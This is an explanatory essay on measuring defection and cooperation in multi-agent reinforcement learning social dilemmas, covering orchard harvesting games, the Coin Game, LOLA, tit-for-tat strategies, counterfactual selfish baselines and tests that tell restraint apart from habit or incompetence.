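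A group can also stay within a threshold based on the current stock while keeping a lake depleted. If only 20 tons are left, a group that catches 10 tons a month never exceeds the threshold, and the lake never recovers, though a full one would supply 50 tons. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a fixed reference point, the level at which a shared energy reserve replenishes fastest. Four agents drew on the reserve without communicating, and the researchers measured how far it fell below that level. In the scarcest setting, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all pushed the reserve below it within five to seven rounds. The researchers calculated that even self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they had valued the next round at 95% of the current one. This is good evidence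 that the groups took too much, but the measure doesn't show how much of the excess each agent took.

### Rules about which apples to leave

In an orchard, researchers can limit which apples an agent takes instead of how many. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) does this in a version of Harvest without a tagging beam. One agent proposes a contract before the episode, and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, any agent that picks an apple with fewer than four others within a radius of 5 pays a fine, which the other agents share equally. The contract can set the fine anywhere from 0 to 10 times the reward for an apple.

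The purpose of the contract is to change incentives, but the same rule could supply a label:

$$\ell_i = \frac{\text{agent } i\text{'s pickups with fewer than four apples nearby}}{\text{all of agent } i\text{'s pickups}} .$$

This formula does not include a fair share. An agent could take 90% of the harvest from dense patches and score zero. A slower agent that reaches each patch late and eats what is left would score much higher, even though the faster agent depleted the patches more.

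The cut-off is also a choice. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) describe the restraint needed in a similar orchard as leaving the last apple on each tree, while Wu's reputation rule protects the last two apples in an observer's view. The radius matters too, because in the original Harvest only apples within two tiles help a spot regrow. If that rule applies, an agent can pick an apple whose four neighbours are all three tiles away without a fine, even though none of them will help it regrow.

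Breaking the rule also doesn't always harm another agent. With only two agents in Harvest, training each one selfishly gave a higher group total than using contracts or training both to maximize the total. *Formal Contracts* attributes this to the grid being large enough for the two agents to avoid each other. An agent that eats sparse apples in its own corner may mainly be hurting itself.

### Rounds, episodes and averages

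Suppose each agent's limit in the two-patch orchard is an equal share of the regrowth, which is 2 apples per round, or 20 per episode. Only one agent collects in each round, taking 2 apples from each patch. A collects in six rounds of the first episode and four of the second, and B collects in the rest. Both patches refill every time.

| Limit on each agent | A's harvest | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
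| 2 apples in any round | 4 apples in 10 of the 20 rounds | Over in half the rounds |
| 20 apples in any episode | 24, then 16 | Over in the first episode |
| 20 apples per episode on average | 20 | Never over |

Here the average gives the most sensible answer, because the agents are taking turns and nothing is lost. It would give the least sensible answer in GovSim. If five agents empty the lake in the first month by catching 20 tons each, they catch nothing for the remaining eleven months, so each averages less than 2 tons a month over the year, far below the sustainable 10. An agent can make up for an unequal division by leaving more for the others later, but that can't restore a stock that has collapsed. A limit meant to protect the stock therefore has to apply within the time it takes to do lasting damage, while a limit meant to keep shares equal can cover a much longer period.

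### How often luck exceeds the limit

Two agents with the same policy will rarely collect exactly the same number of apples. Suppose that 100 apples appear in an episode and that each is equally likely to go to A or B, like a series of fair coin tosses. A researcher labels an agent as defecting if it takes more than 55. The chance that A does so is

$$\Pr(X > 55) = \frac{1}{2^{100}} \sum_{k=56}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \approx 0.136 .$$

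So A gets the label in about 14% of episodes, and one of the two agents gets it in about 27%. If the researcher runs 20 episodes and calls A a defector for exceeding the limit even once, the chance of falsely labeling A rises to about 95%. If the limit were exactly an equal share, one of the agents would exceed it in 92% of episodes, because they rarely collect exactly 50 apples each.

With a longer record of 1,000 apples and the same 55% limit, A exceeds the limit by luck less than 0.1% of the time. But apples in an orchard usually grow in clusters, and an agent that reaches a cluster first may eat all of it. If the 100 apples come in ten clusters of ten, and a coin toss decides which agent gets each cluster, A takes more than 55 apples whenever it wins at least six clusters. The chance of that is about 38%, so a sensible limit can't be based on the number of apples alone. Researchers can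 run two copies of the same policy from randomised starting points, record how unequal their harvests are, and flag only differences that luck seldom produces.

### Speed and a good starting place

A longer record won't remove differences in ability. Suppose 6 apples appear in each round and rot at the end of it. A is fast enough to pick 3, and B can pick only 2. After ten rounds, A has 30 apples, B has 20, and 10 have rotted. A has taken 60% of the harvest, 5 apples more than an equal share. But B would have collected 20 even without A, so if A had stopped at 25, 5 more apples would have rotted and B would have gained nothing. If only 4 apples appeared in each round, B could have picked the third apple that A took.

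Starting position can have the same effect. Suppose A and B live in separate rooms with no door between them, and A's room grows 5 apples a round while B's grows 3. After ten rounds, A has 50 apples and B has 30. A has 10 more than an equal share, but B couldn't have reached any of A's apples. If we define shares in proportion to access, they are 50 and 30, so A has taken exactly its share. That seems right while the rooms are sealed. If a door opens and A is still nearer to the richer room, the same definition would give A a larger share just because of where the designers put it.

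### Two players who disagreed about fairness

An early experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma turned into a dispute over fair shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, it took place in early 1950. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, asked two colleagues to play the game 100 times in a row. The players were the economist Armen Alchian and RAND's John Williams. They couldn't talk, but wrote down comments as they played. The payoffs, in cents, were unequal:

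| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian 0.5, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams 0.5 |

If both had cooperated throughout, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. According to the essay *fairness vs goodness*, Williams soon aimed for steady cooperation. Alchian took longer to see its benefits, and then thought they should finish with about the same amount, so he defected occasionally to close the gap. Williams punished him for it and wrote, "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way." Alchian's comment was "He won't share."

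Alchian could have equalised their earnings by defecting in 20 of the 100 rounds, if Williams had kept cooperating. Each would then have earned 60 cents, but their total would have fallen from 150 cents to 120. They actually earned only 105 cents in total, 40 for Alchian and 65 for Williams.

Williams could also have argued that steady cooperation was fair. Constant mutual defection would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, and steady cooperation would have earned each of them 50 cents more. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed a "split-the-difference principle" for bargains. If the difference is the gain over mutual defection, steady cooperation already splits it equally. So even if both players cared about fairness, they may have disagreed about whether to equalise their earnings or their gains.

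*fairness vs goodness* sides with Williams because steady cooperation produces the most in total, and suggests that he could have paid Alchian a bribe of 25 cents, leaving each with 75 cents. Gatherers can't hand over apples, but if the supply is fixed, one can leave apples where the other will find them, which has much the same effect.

### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, reproduced this kind of dispute with learning agents. They use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where separately trained agents follow incompatible principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit both. In their simplest example, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1, and if both choose S, they get 2 each. With $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the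 players' expected payoffs, three standard principles recommend different choices:

| Principle | What it maximises | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $V_1 + V_2$ | Always B, for 4 and 1 |
| Egalitarian | $\min(V_1, V_2)$ | Always S, for 2 and 2 |
| Nash | $V_1 \cdot V_2$ | A shared coin toss between B and S, for 3 and 1.5 on average |

Some claims of fairness are unreasonable. If two players could receive either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, respectively, the second player might prefer 1 and 11, but could not justify that choice by any principle that treats the players impartially.

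Stastny and colleagues then studied this dispute on a grid, using a version of the Coin Game. The two players can collect one kind of coin only by stepping on it together, and one player always benefits more from this. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the second kind. Their total reward is highest if they always take the joint coins. Under a principle that also accounts for inequality, the disadvantaged player may sometimes take a coin of its own.

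Each agent in this experiment learned a cooperative policy based on one of these principles, and a punishment policy to use when its partner departed from that principle. Some agents classified their partner's attempts to reduce inequality as defection and punished the partner. Agents trained separately on the same principle did only slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair, but agents trained on different principles did much worse.

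As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable principles. An agent punishes its partner only if the partner's behaviour fits none of them. This greatly improved results when the two agents' sets overlapped, but it also made flexible agents exploitable, because an agent that accepts either principle ends up following the one that a stubborn partner insists on.

A researcher who judges gatherers by the group total may label an agent trained to reduce inequality a defector, which is the same mistake the punishing agents make. But not every large harvest reflects a normative disagreement. Alchian had a view about what he was owed, and Stastny and colleagues built principles of fairness into their agents' training. Independent learners in an orchard are trained to maximise their own reward, and nothing in that training gives them a principle of fairness to disagree about.

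### Is excess wrong in itself?

Under Turner's definition with equal weights, taking more than a fair share is defection only if it lowers the group total. An advantage of this definition is that an agent doesn't count as defecting merely because it is lucky, fast or well placed, as long as the others lose no more than it gains from its extra apples. But an agent that takes three-quarters of a fixed supply and leaves a quarter for an equally able partner doesn't count as defecting either.

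The opposing view is that such a partner has been wronged even though the total is unchanged. A group total counts apples without regard to who gets them, and an agent left with almost nothing has little reason to care that the sum is high. Supporters of this view can keep Turner's first condition, personal gain, and replace the second with a fall in the smallest payoff:

$$\min_j P_j(a, s_{-i}) < \min_j P_j(s_i, s_{-i}) .$$

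Taking three-quarters of the fixed supply instead of half is then defection, because the worse-off agent's harvest falls from 20 to 10. The fast agent among the rotting apples still hasn't defected, because its partner gets 20 apples either way. The agent in the richer sealed room hasn't defected either.

Under strict equality, both agents would count as defectors unless the fast one let apples rot and the one in the rich room left fruit that nobody else could reach. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, which is that a change can increase equality while making some worse off and nobody better off. The objection is a strong reason not to base a label on equal shares alone, even for someone who thinks inequality matters in itself.

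Alchian's plan still counts as defection under only one of the two conditions. If Williams had kept cooperating while Alchian played "defect" in every fifth round, the smaller of their earnings would have risen from 50 cents to 60, so the plan isn't defection under the condition based on the smallest payoff. It is defection under the condition based on the total, because their combined earnings would have fallen by 30 cents.

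## Can defection be measured by the harm done instead of the act?

A fast agent can take more than an equal share without leaving anyone else with fewer apples, and a slow agent can ruin a patch with a single pickup. Some researchers therefore judge agents by how their behaviour changes others' rewards. In a few worlds, the designers set the harm of each pickup in advance. In an orchard, the harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently, so researchers have to choose which alternative behaviour to compare against.

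### Coins with an owner

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, introduced the Coin Game, the two-player world that SocialJax includes as Coins. A red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Every coin therefore has an owner, and the reward rule fixes the harm at 2 points when the other player takes it.

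When a player takes a coin of its own colour, the joint reward rises by 1. When it takes one of the other colour, the joint reward falls by 1. If $q$ is the proportion of coins that go to the player of the matching colour, the average joint reward per coin is

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1 .$$

If two equally fast players take every coin they can, about half the coins go to the player whose colour they match, and the joint reward averages 0 per coin. If each player takes only coins of its own colour, the joint reward is 1 per coin.

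Each player still gains by being greedy. Suppose both colours are equally common and, when both players want a coin, each is equally likely to reach it first. The average points per coin are then those of a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Blue takes only blue coins | Blue takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Red takes only red coins** | 0.5 each | Red −0.25, Blue 0.75 |
| **Red takes every coin** | Red 0.75, Blue −0.25 | 0 each |

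### The share of matching coins

The usual score in this game is the percentage of collected coins that match the collector's colour. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* to test a training method called LOLA. It was an early example of opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence what its partner learns.

An ordinary learner changes its policy parameters $\theta^1$ to increase $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, the reward it can expect given its partner's current parameters $\theta^2$. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

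$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2),$$

where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the change it expects from its partner's next learning step. That step depends partly on how the LOLA agent behaves, so the agent can gain by behaving in ways that teach its partner to cooperate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1 per round and mutual defection −2, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

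In the Coin Game, ordinary learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when each agent had access to its partner's exact parameters, and about 60% were when it had to estimate those parameters from behaviour. By the formula above, the joint reward is about 0.6 points per coin at 80% and 0.2 at 60%.

The score is a percentage, so it doesn't depend on how much an agent does. An agent that picks up one coin of its own colour and then stands still scores 100%. In Foerster and colleagues' version, a new coin appears only after a player picks up the previous one, so an idle agent can stop new coins from appearing. If the partner takes only coins of its own colour, it will collect one more on average before a coin appears that neither player will pick up.

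Skill also affects the score, even when an agent's aim stays the same. Suppose 10 red and 10 blue coins appear, red tries to collect all of them, and blue tries to collect only the blue ones. If red is as fast as blue, it collects all 10 red coins and 5 blue ones, so 67% of its coins match its colour. If red is slower and reaches only 1 blue coin first, 91% match.

Details in the code can also matter. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that the original LOLA code had bugs that made its Coin Game results irreproducible. One bug gave the coin to red whenever both players reached it at once. If two greedy players are otherwise equally fast and this advantage gives red 60% of the coins of each colour, both still have a matching share of 50%. But red gains 0.2 points per coin on average and blue loses 0.2, and neither the score nor the joint reward would show this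 difference.

Apples in an orchard have no colour or owner. A researcher could assign each patch to an agent and count the apples each agent takes from others' patches, but the harm done by taking an apple would still vary. In the two-patch orchard, B loses 18 apples if A steals 2 in round 1, but none if A steals 2 in round 10.

### Keeping an account of a partner's gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that could respond to defection even when no single action counts as defecting. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, uses simulations to estimate how much a partner gains by departing from cooperation:

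1. Before the game, train one pair of agents on their own rewards to get a defecting policy, and another pair on the sum of both agents' rewards to get a cooperative policy.
2. Start by playing the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's actions, check whether the cooperative policy would have chosen the same one. If so, the partner's debit for that step is zero.
3. If not, simulate the game many times from that point. In half the simulations, the partner starts with the action it actually took, and in the other half with the action that the cooperative policy recommends. Both players then follow the cooperative policies. The debit is the difference in the partner's average reward.
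4. Add each debit to a running total, and keep cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
5. When the total passes the threshold, play the defecting policy long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. Then reset the total to zero and cooperate again.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward that the partner can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, if both players cooperate from then on. If the partner takes action $a_t$ and the cooperative policy recommends $a_t^C$, the debit is

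$$D_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, a_t^C) .$$

The threshold allows for errors in the simulations. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets a partner gain more before the agent responds.

An agent that judges actions by their value tolerates harmless differences. Suppose a red coin lies two steps up and one step to the left of the red player. The cooperative policy might go left first, while the partner goes up first. If both routes take equally long and nothing else changes, the partner gains nothing by going up first, so the debit is zero on average.

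To see whether this tolerance matters, Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a strategy called Grim, which defects forever once its partner takes any action that its own cooperative policy wouldn't have taken. The table gives the average points that each strategy earned in the Coin Game:

| Strategy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 68 |
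| Always defect | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 2 |

Grim did almost exactly as well as constant defection, because it treated even separately trained cooperators as defectors. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat cooperated with cooperators and lost much less to defectors than constant cooperation did. It also made cooperation worthwhile for its partner, who earned 65 points by cooperating and 32 by defecting. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against this strategy, the learner came to cooperate. Learners trained against a constant cooperator or a constant defector learned to grab every coin.

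These results also show the problem with counting matching coins. The defector's 109 points and the cooperator's −56 are what we would expect if the defector took all of its own coins and about 61% of its partner's. About 62% of the coins the defector took would then match its colour, a slightly higher share than for the LOLA agents that had to estimate their partner's parameters.

The debit, however, measures the partner's gain, not the harm it does. In the two-patch orchard, one way to reach the highest group total is for A and B each to take 2 apples a round from their own patch until round 10, then 2 from each patch, finishing with 22 each. Suppose this is the cooperative policy, but A raids B's patch in round 1 and then returns to the policy. If B leaves the surviving patch to A until round 10, A still finishes with 22, because it simply took its 2 extra apples earlier. A's debit is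 zero, although B finishes with 4 apples instead of 22. Gain is the right quantity for an agent meant to remove its partner's incentive to defect, but a researcher who used the debit to label policies would miss any harm that didn't benefit the defector.

The method also assumes that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that players can combine policies from different cooperative pairs and still get the highest total. The two-patch orchard violates this assumption. A and B can keep to their own patches until the last round or swap patches every round, and either convention keeps the orchard productive. But if A swaps while B stays home, they meet at B's patch in round 2 and empty it. Each player's policy would be cooperative if the other followed the same convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich treat the choice between conventions as a separate coordination problem and leave it for later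 work.

### Watching only one's own rewards

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat requires the agent to see what its partner does and to simulate the consequences. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposes a simpler strategy for agents that can't do this. The agent cooperates as long as its own rewards are about what it would expect with a cooperative partner, and defects when they fall too low.

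One test of this idea used Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Each can only walk around its own five-by-five grid and catch fish by stepping on them. Fish start young on one side, where they are worth 1, and swim to the other side, where they are mature and worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other agent. Neither agent can see whether the other does this, but each can tell from its own catch whether mature fish are arriving.

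Let $\rho_{CC}$ be the agent's average reward per step when both cooperate, and $\rho_{CD}$ its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects. In the basic version, the agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above

$$T = (1-\alpha)\rho_{CC} + \alpha\rho_{CD},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the agent more lenient. For short games, Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced $\rho_{CC}$ with a figure from the unluckier simulated games between cooperators. In one Fishery example, they used the lowest tenth, so that an ordinary run of bad luck wouldn't look like defection. The resulting agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

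In the two-patch orchard, this response would come too late. B averages 2 apples a round if A leaves its patch alone, but only 0.2 over the ten rounds if A raids it in round 1. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the threshold is 1.55. B still collects 2 apples in the round of the raid, so its average doesn't fall below the threshold until round 2, when its patch is already dead. Peysakhovich and Lerer's long-run guarantees assume that average rewards don't depend on where the game starts, which isn't true in an orchard where stripped patches never recover.

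The strategy can also fail when harm is rare but large. Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of the video game Pong in which each goal gives the scorer 1 point and takes 2 from its opponent, so the players do best together by keeping the ball in play. In a risky version, each goal instead has a 10% chance of taking 20 points from the opponent. The expected loss is still 2 points, but after ten goals against it, an agent has a 35% chance of having lost nothing.

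With the consequentialist agent, a partner earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting in the ordinary version, but 5.7 points less in risky games of 1,000 steps. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the partner earned more by cooperating in both versions, by 2.6 and 2.5 points. This is because the debit depends on what the partner can expect to gain by scoring, not on whether the opponent happens to lose points.

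Bad luck can also make an innocent partner look guilty. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice. One die usually gives an even split, and the other usually gives an uneven one. If the fairer die happens to give an uneven split, an agent that judges only by outcomes will call the person who chose it a defector. The people in the experiment also relied heavily on the outcome rather than the choice. In an orchard, B's rewards may fall because A raided its patch, because few apples happened to regrow, or because B moved badly, and B's reward total alone doesn't show which.

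In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue that judgments of helping depend on both a person's intention and the difference their action made. Judging that difference requires imagining what would have happened without the action. Their model combines inferred intentions with simulations of these alternatives.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures an agent's influence without using rewards, by examining how its action changes the probabilities that its teammates' policies give to their next moves. If one agent opens a locked passage towards a shared target, for example, its teammate becomes more certain about going that way. This is useful when success is hard to measure, but a teammate can become more certain without benefiting.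 If B can see apples on both sides and A eats all those on the left, B may become more certain about going right while having fewer apples to collect.

### Comparing an agent with a selfish substitute

*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) measures cooperation against what a self-interested agent would have done in a similar situation. The comparison takes the other agents' behaviour as given and covers a chosen period and area. Princeton University's announcement of Barnett's doctoral defence, *Samuel Barnett FPO* (2024), describes an earlier form of the measure as a way to distinguish genuine cooperation from self-interest when both lead to the same outcome.

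Barnett and colleagues score behaviour, so two agents in the same orchard can get different results, whereas the self-interest level that Willis and colleagues estimated is a property of a whole game.

The harm to others can be worked out in four steps:

1. Fix the policies of all the other agents.
2. Treat those agents as part of the environment. The game then becomes a Markov decision process, a problem in which a single agent chooses actions to maximise its own reward.
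3. Solve that problem to find the agent's best response within the chosen horizon.
4. Compare the rewards that the others receive when the agent follows its actual policy with those they would receive if it followed the best response.

If $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s actual policy, $\pi_i^*$ its best response, $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of the others and $V_j^H$ agent $j$'s expected reward within horizon $H$, a simple formula for this comparison is

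$$C_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \Bigl[ V_j^H(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V_j^H(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) \Bigr] .$$

An agent's score is positive if the others are better off than they would be with a selfish agent in its place, and negative if they are worse off. We can calculate it without deciding who owns each apple, what a fair share is, or how much aggression counts as defection.

According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), reducing a game to a single-agent problem is exact if the other agents' policies are fixed but invalid if the agents are learning simultaneously. Researchers should therefore make this comparison after training, with the policies fixed. Fixing B's policy differs from replaying its recorded moves, because the policy may include responses to a raid that never occurred in the recorded episode.

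Barnett and colleagues applied their measure to varied behaviours in several social dilemmas and predator-prey worlds. They conclude that defining cooperation clearly matters, and they recommend the measure to people who need to establish that a system behaves cooperatively. The calculation involves solving only one agent's problem at a time, but in a large grid world researchers would usually have to approximate the solution by training another agent. If that agent never discovers that it could raid B's patch, the measure gives the real A no credit for leaving the patch alone.

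### The same restraint can be worth 18 apples or none

Even an exact solution can leave the score undetermined. In the two-patch orchard, suppose B takes 2 apples a round from its own patch and doesn't respond to raids. A does the same in its own patch, so each finishes with 20. A selfish substitute would finish with 22 by raiding B's patch once, but it could do so in any round. If it raided in round $t$, B would finish with $2t$ apples, and A's actual restraint would therefore be worth

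$$20 - 2t$$

apples to B.

| Round of the selfish raid | Selfish agent's apples | B's apples after the raid | Score for A's actual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 22 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 22 | 20 | 0 |

A purely self-interested agent has no reason to prefer one round over another, because its total is the same either way. So "what a self-interested agent would have done" doesn't identify a single outcome, even though A's behaviour and B's policy are fixed.

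Discounting removes the tie. If an apple in the next round is worth $\delta$ of an apple now, a raid in round $t$ adds $2\delta^{t-1}$ to A's discounted reward. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the best time to raid is round 1, and A's restraint saves B 18 apples. This holds even at $\delta = 0.999$, where waiting one round lowers A's discounted reward by only 0.002 of an apple. Discounting B's losses too lowers the score.

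Researchers can also choose a rule for breaking ties. If the selfish substitute picks the least harmful of its best responses, it raids in round 10 and A scores 0. If it picks the most harmful, A scores 18. Choosing a round at random gives an average score of 9. The least harmful rule is the most cautious, because A gets credit only for harm that every best response would have caused. Reporting the lowest and highest scores would be better still, since a range of 0 to 18 shows that the label depends on the tie-break. With a trained substitute, the learning algorithm and random seed might break the tie without the researchers noticing.

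The horizon changes the range too. If the comparison covers only the first $H$ rounds, and the selfish agent can raid in any of them, A's score lies between 0 and $2(H-1)$. With a horizon of one round, the score is 0, because B still collects its usual 2 apples in round 1 and doesn't find the patch dead until round 2. With a horizon of five rounds, the score can be as high as 8. A short horizon therefore leaves out most of the damage that makes overharvesting a dilemma. A narrow area could similarly exclude agents elsewhere who are harmed by the raid.

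### Peaceful behaviour that scores zero

If A and B are in sealed rooms, A's score is zero, however peaceful the two agents look, because nothing A does can affect B. An agent can also score zero while benefiting others. In Externality Mushrooms, agents were generally better off eating more green mushrooms, which also reward everyone else. If eating them is an agent's best response, an agent that does so scores zero, because a selfish substitute would have done the same.

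Comparing an agent with a selfish one shows whether it gave the others more than self-interest alone would have given them. An agent therefore gets no credit for benefits that a selfish agent would also have produced, though this may seem unfair. A researcher who wants to know whether the group benefits can look at the group total.

The result is harder to accept when agents cooperate because their partners reciprocate. Suppose B retaliates by harvesting A's patch, so that a raid in round 1 leaves A with only 6 apples. A can still get 22 by waiting until round 9 or 10 to raid, and B then finishes with 20, as it would without a raid. A's restraint therefore scores 0 under every tie-break rule. If B never retaliated, the same restraint could score 18, even though the record of an episode in which A stays home would be identical.

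A selfish learner also scores zero if it responds perfectly to a partner that uses approximate Markov tit-for-tat, because the strategy makes cooperation more profitable than defection. Foerster and colleagues likewise describe their LOLA agents as learning to cooperate out of self-interest. Many people would count such reciprocity as cooperation, and it is the main way these methods keep both players from defecting. Under the stricter view in Turner's definition, however, an agent that cannot gain by defecting has no defection to refrain from. A study that uses a selfish baseline should therefore not treat a score of zero as evidence that reciprocity has failed.

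Agents can also score zero whether the orchard is healthy or ruined. If A and B take everything they can from the start, and discounting makes earlier apples more valuable, each is already playing its best response to the other. Both score zero and finish with 4 apples each. If A instead takes nothing while B takes 2 apples from each patch every round, both patches keep refilling and B finishes with 40. A selfish substitute for A would have left B with 4, so A scores 36, the highest score in this orchard, by letting B have everything.

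The formula gives A the same credit whether it left the apples for B or failed to collect them. If A stands still for all ten rounds and B keeps to its own patch, B also ends up with 20 apples. If the selfish substitute would have raided in round 1, A then scores 18, the same as if it had harvested its own patch carefully and left B's alone.

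## Can restraint be told apart from avoidance, habit or incompetence?

An agent that stands still can earn the same credit as one that harvests carefully, because both leave the same apples for their partner. Every criterion that researchers compute from trajectories, the records of where agents went and what they took, has this problem. Two agents may stay apart and leave apples unpicked for very different reasons and still produce the same trajectories. More data of the same kind can't solve this identification problem, because several explanations fit the data equally well.

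Bayes' rule makes this precise. If $D$ is the set of recorded trajectories and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two explanations, then

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid E_1)}{P(D \mid E_2)} \cdot \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)} .$$

When both explanations make the trajectories equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, so a researcher who began by thinking the explanations equally plausible will still think so after a million episodes. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change the world or the agents so that the explanations predict different behaviour. This can work because a policy covers every observation an agent might receive, including those that never came up in the recorded trajectories.

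Anthropologists face the same problem when they ask whether small-scale societies conserve the animals they hunt. A village may leave plenty of game because it has few hunters. Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, therefore count a practice as conservation only if it limits overharvesting or environmental damage and people designed it to do so. They conclude that sustainable use is widespread but voluntary conservation is rare. The test proposed in *Conservation by native peoples* (1994) doesn't depend on design. It counts hunters as conserving if they accept a smaller catch now in exchange for sustainable catches later. This excludes hunters who couldn't have caught more, but it doesn't distinguish hunters who save game for themselves from those who save it for others.

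### Four explanations and how to test them

Suppose agents A and B spend every episode at opposite ends of a regrowing orchard, and many apples are left at the end. A's behaviour has at least four possible explanations:

- A is holding back for B's sake. It leaves apples it could profitably take, and it would behave differently if B couldn't use them.
- A is keeping up its own stock. The apples it leaves will seed others that it can collect later.
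- A is avoiding collisions. Two agents that head for the same apple waste a trip, so A stays away from B and from the apples near B.
- A lacks skill or is following a habit. It can't find the other apples, or it repeats a route that brought reward during training.

The table gives the behaviour that each explanation predicts when a researcher changes something.

| Change | Restraint for B's sake | Stock-keeping | Collision avoidance | Poor skill or habit |
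|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove B | A takes apples it used to leave | A still leaves enough to regrow | A spreads into B's half | Little change |
| Replace B with a greedy agent | A keeps leaving apples, unless its restraint depends on B's | A stops saving apples that the newcomer would take | A keeps away from the newcomer | Little change |
| Put an idle agent in A's half instead of B | A takes apples that the idle agent won't use | A still leaves enough to regrow | A moves away from the idle agent | Little change |
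| Swap starting sides | A leaves apples for B on the new side too | A saves apples wherever it now collects | A avoids B on either side | A goes back to its old side or collects much less |
| Thin out the apples | A leaves more if B is running short | A leaves a larger share, to protect regrowth | A's distance from B matters more than the number of apples | A takes any apple it runs into, even the last |
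| Train a new agent alone | It leaves fewer apples than A did | It leaves about as many as A did | It uses the whole orchard | It also misses many apples |

In the two-patch orchard, A collects 20 apples in ten rounds while B works the other patch. With B gone, A could take 2 apples from each patch every round and finish with 40. If it does, it already had the skill, and B's presence was keeping it out of the other patch. If it still collects only 20, habit or poor skill is more likely. The test is less reliable if A trained with B in every episode, because A has then never seen the orchard without B, and neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar input. Researchers could leave B out of some training episodes, though that might change what A learns.

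Removing B doesn't separate restraint from collision avoidance, since A expands into the other patch either way. An idle partner standing in the middle of A's patch is more informative. If A was avoiding collisions, it should leave for the other patch. If A was holding back for B's sake, it should collect from both patches, since it now has nobody to leave apples for.

Swapping sides mainly tests for habit. It can fail if the two halves look alike and each agent sees only its immediate surroundings, because A may be unable to tell that it has moved. The density test helps to detect poor skill. Unskilled agents can keep apples plentiful just as restrained ones do, as the untrained agents did in Perolat and colleagues' orchard.

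Training a new agent alone shows whether A's behaviour needs a social explanation. For example, Perolat and colleagues' solo agent learned to harvest sustainably. If a solo agent leaves as many apples as A, self-interest is enough to explain why A leaves them, though A may still have learned to do so for another reason.

The table also relies on A's policy responding to each change. An agent trained on the group's total reward may learn to leave apples in a particular place and keep doing so after B is removed. A removal test would then suggest habit, even though the agent learned the behavior because B benefited. To detect such cases, researchers have to vary the training as well as the test.

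### When careful agents look like random ones

Zhang and Zhao (2026) edited the learned policies themselves in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*. Their world is a ring of 64 patches with 448 "cooperators", which produce a resource at some loss to themselves, and 192 "defectors", which only consume it. Agents never change type and can't see one another's types. They learn only whether to stay, move left or move right. They gain from the resource on their patch and lose from crowding.

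The researchers measured clustering by dividing the variance in the number of cooperators per patch by the mean, which gives about 1 when agents are placed at random. Welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. After 200 training episodes, the researchers froze the policies and tested them from the same starting positions in every condition. They treated each of ten training runs as one observation, because even a hundred test episodes with the same policies provide data on only one trained group.

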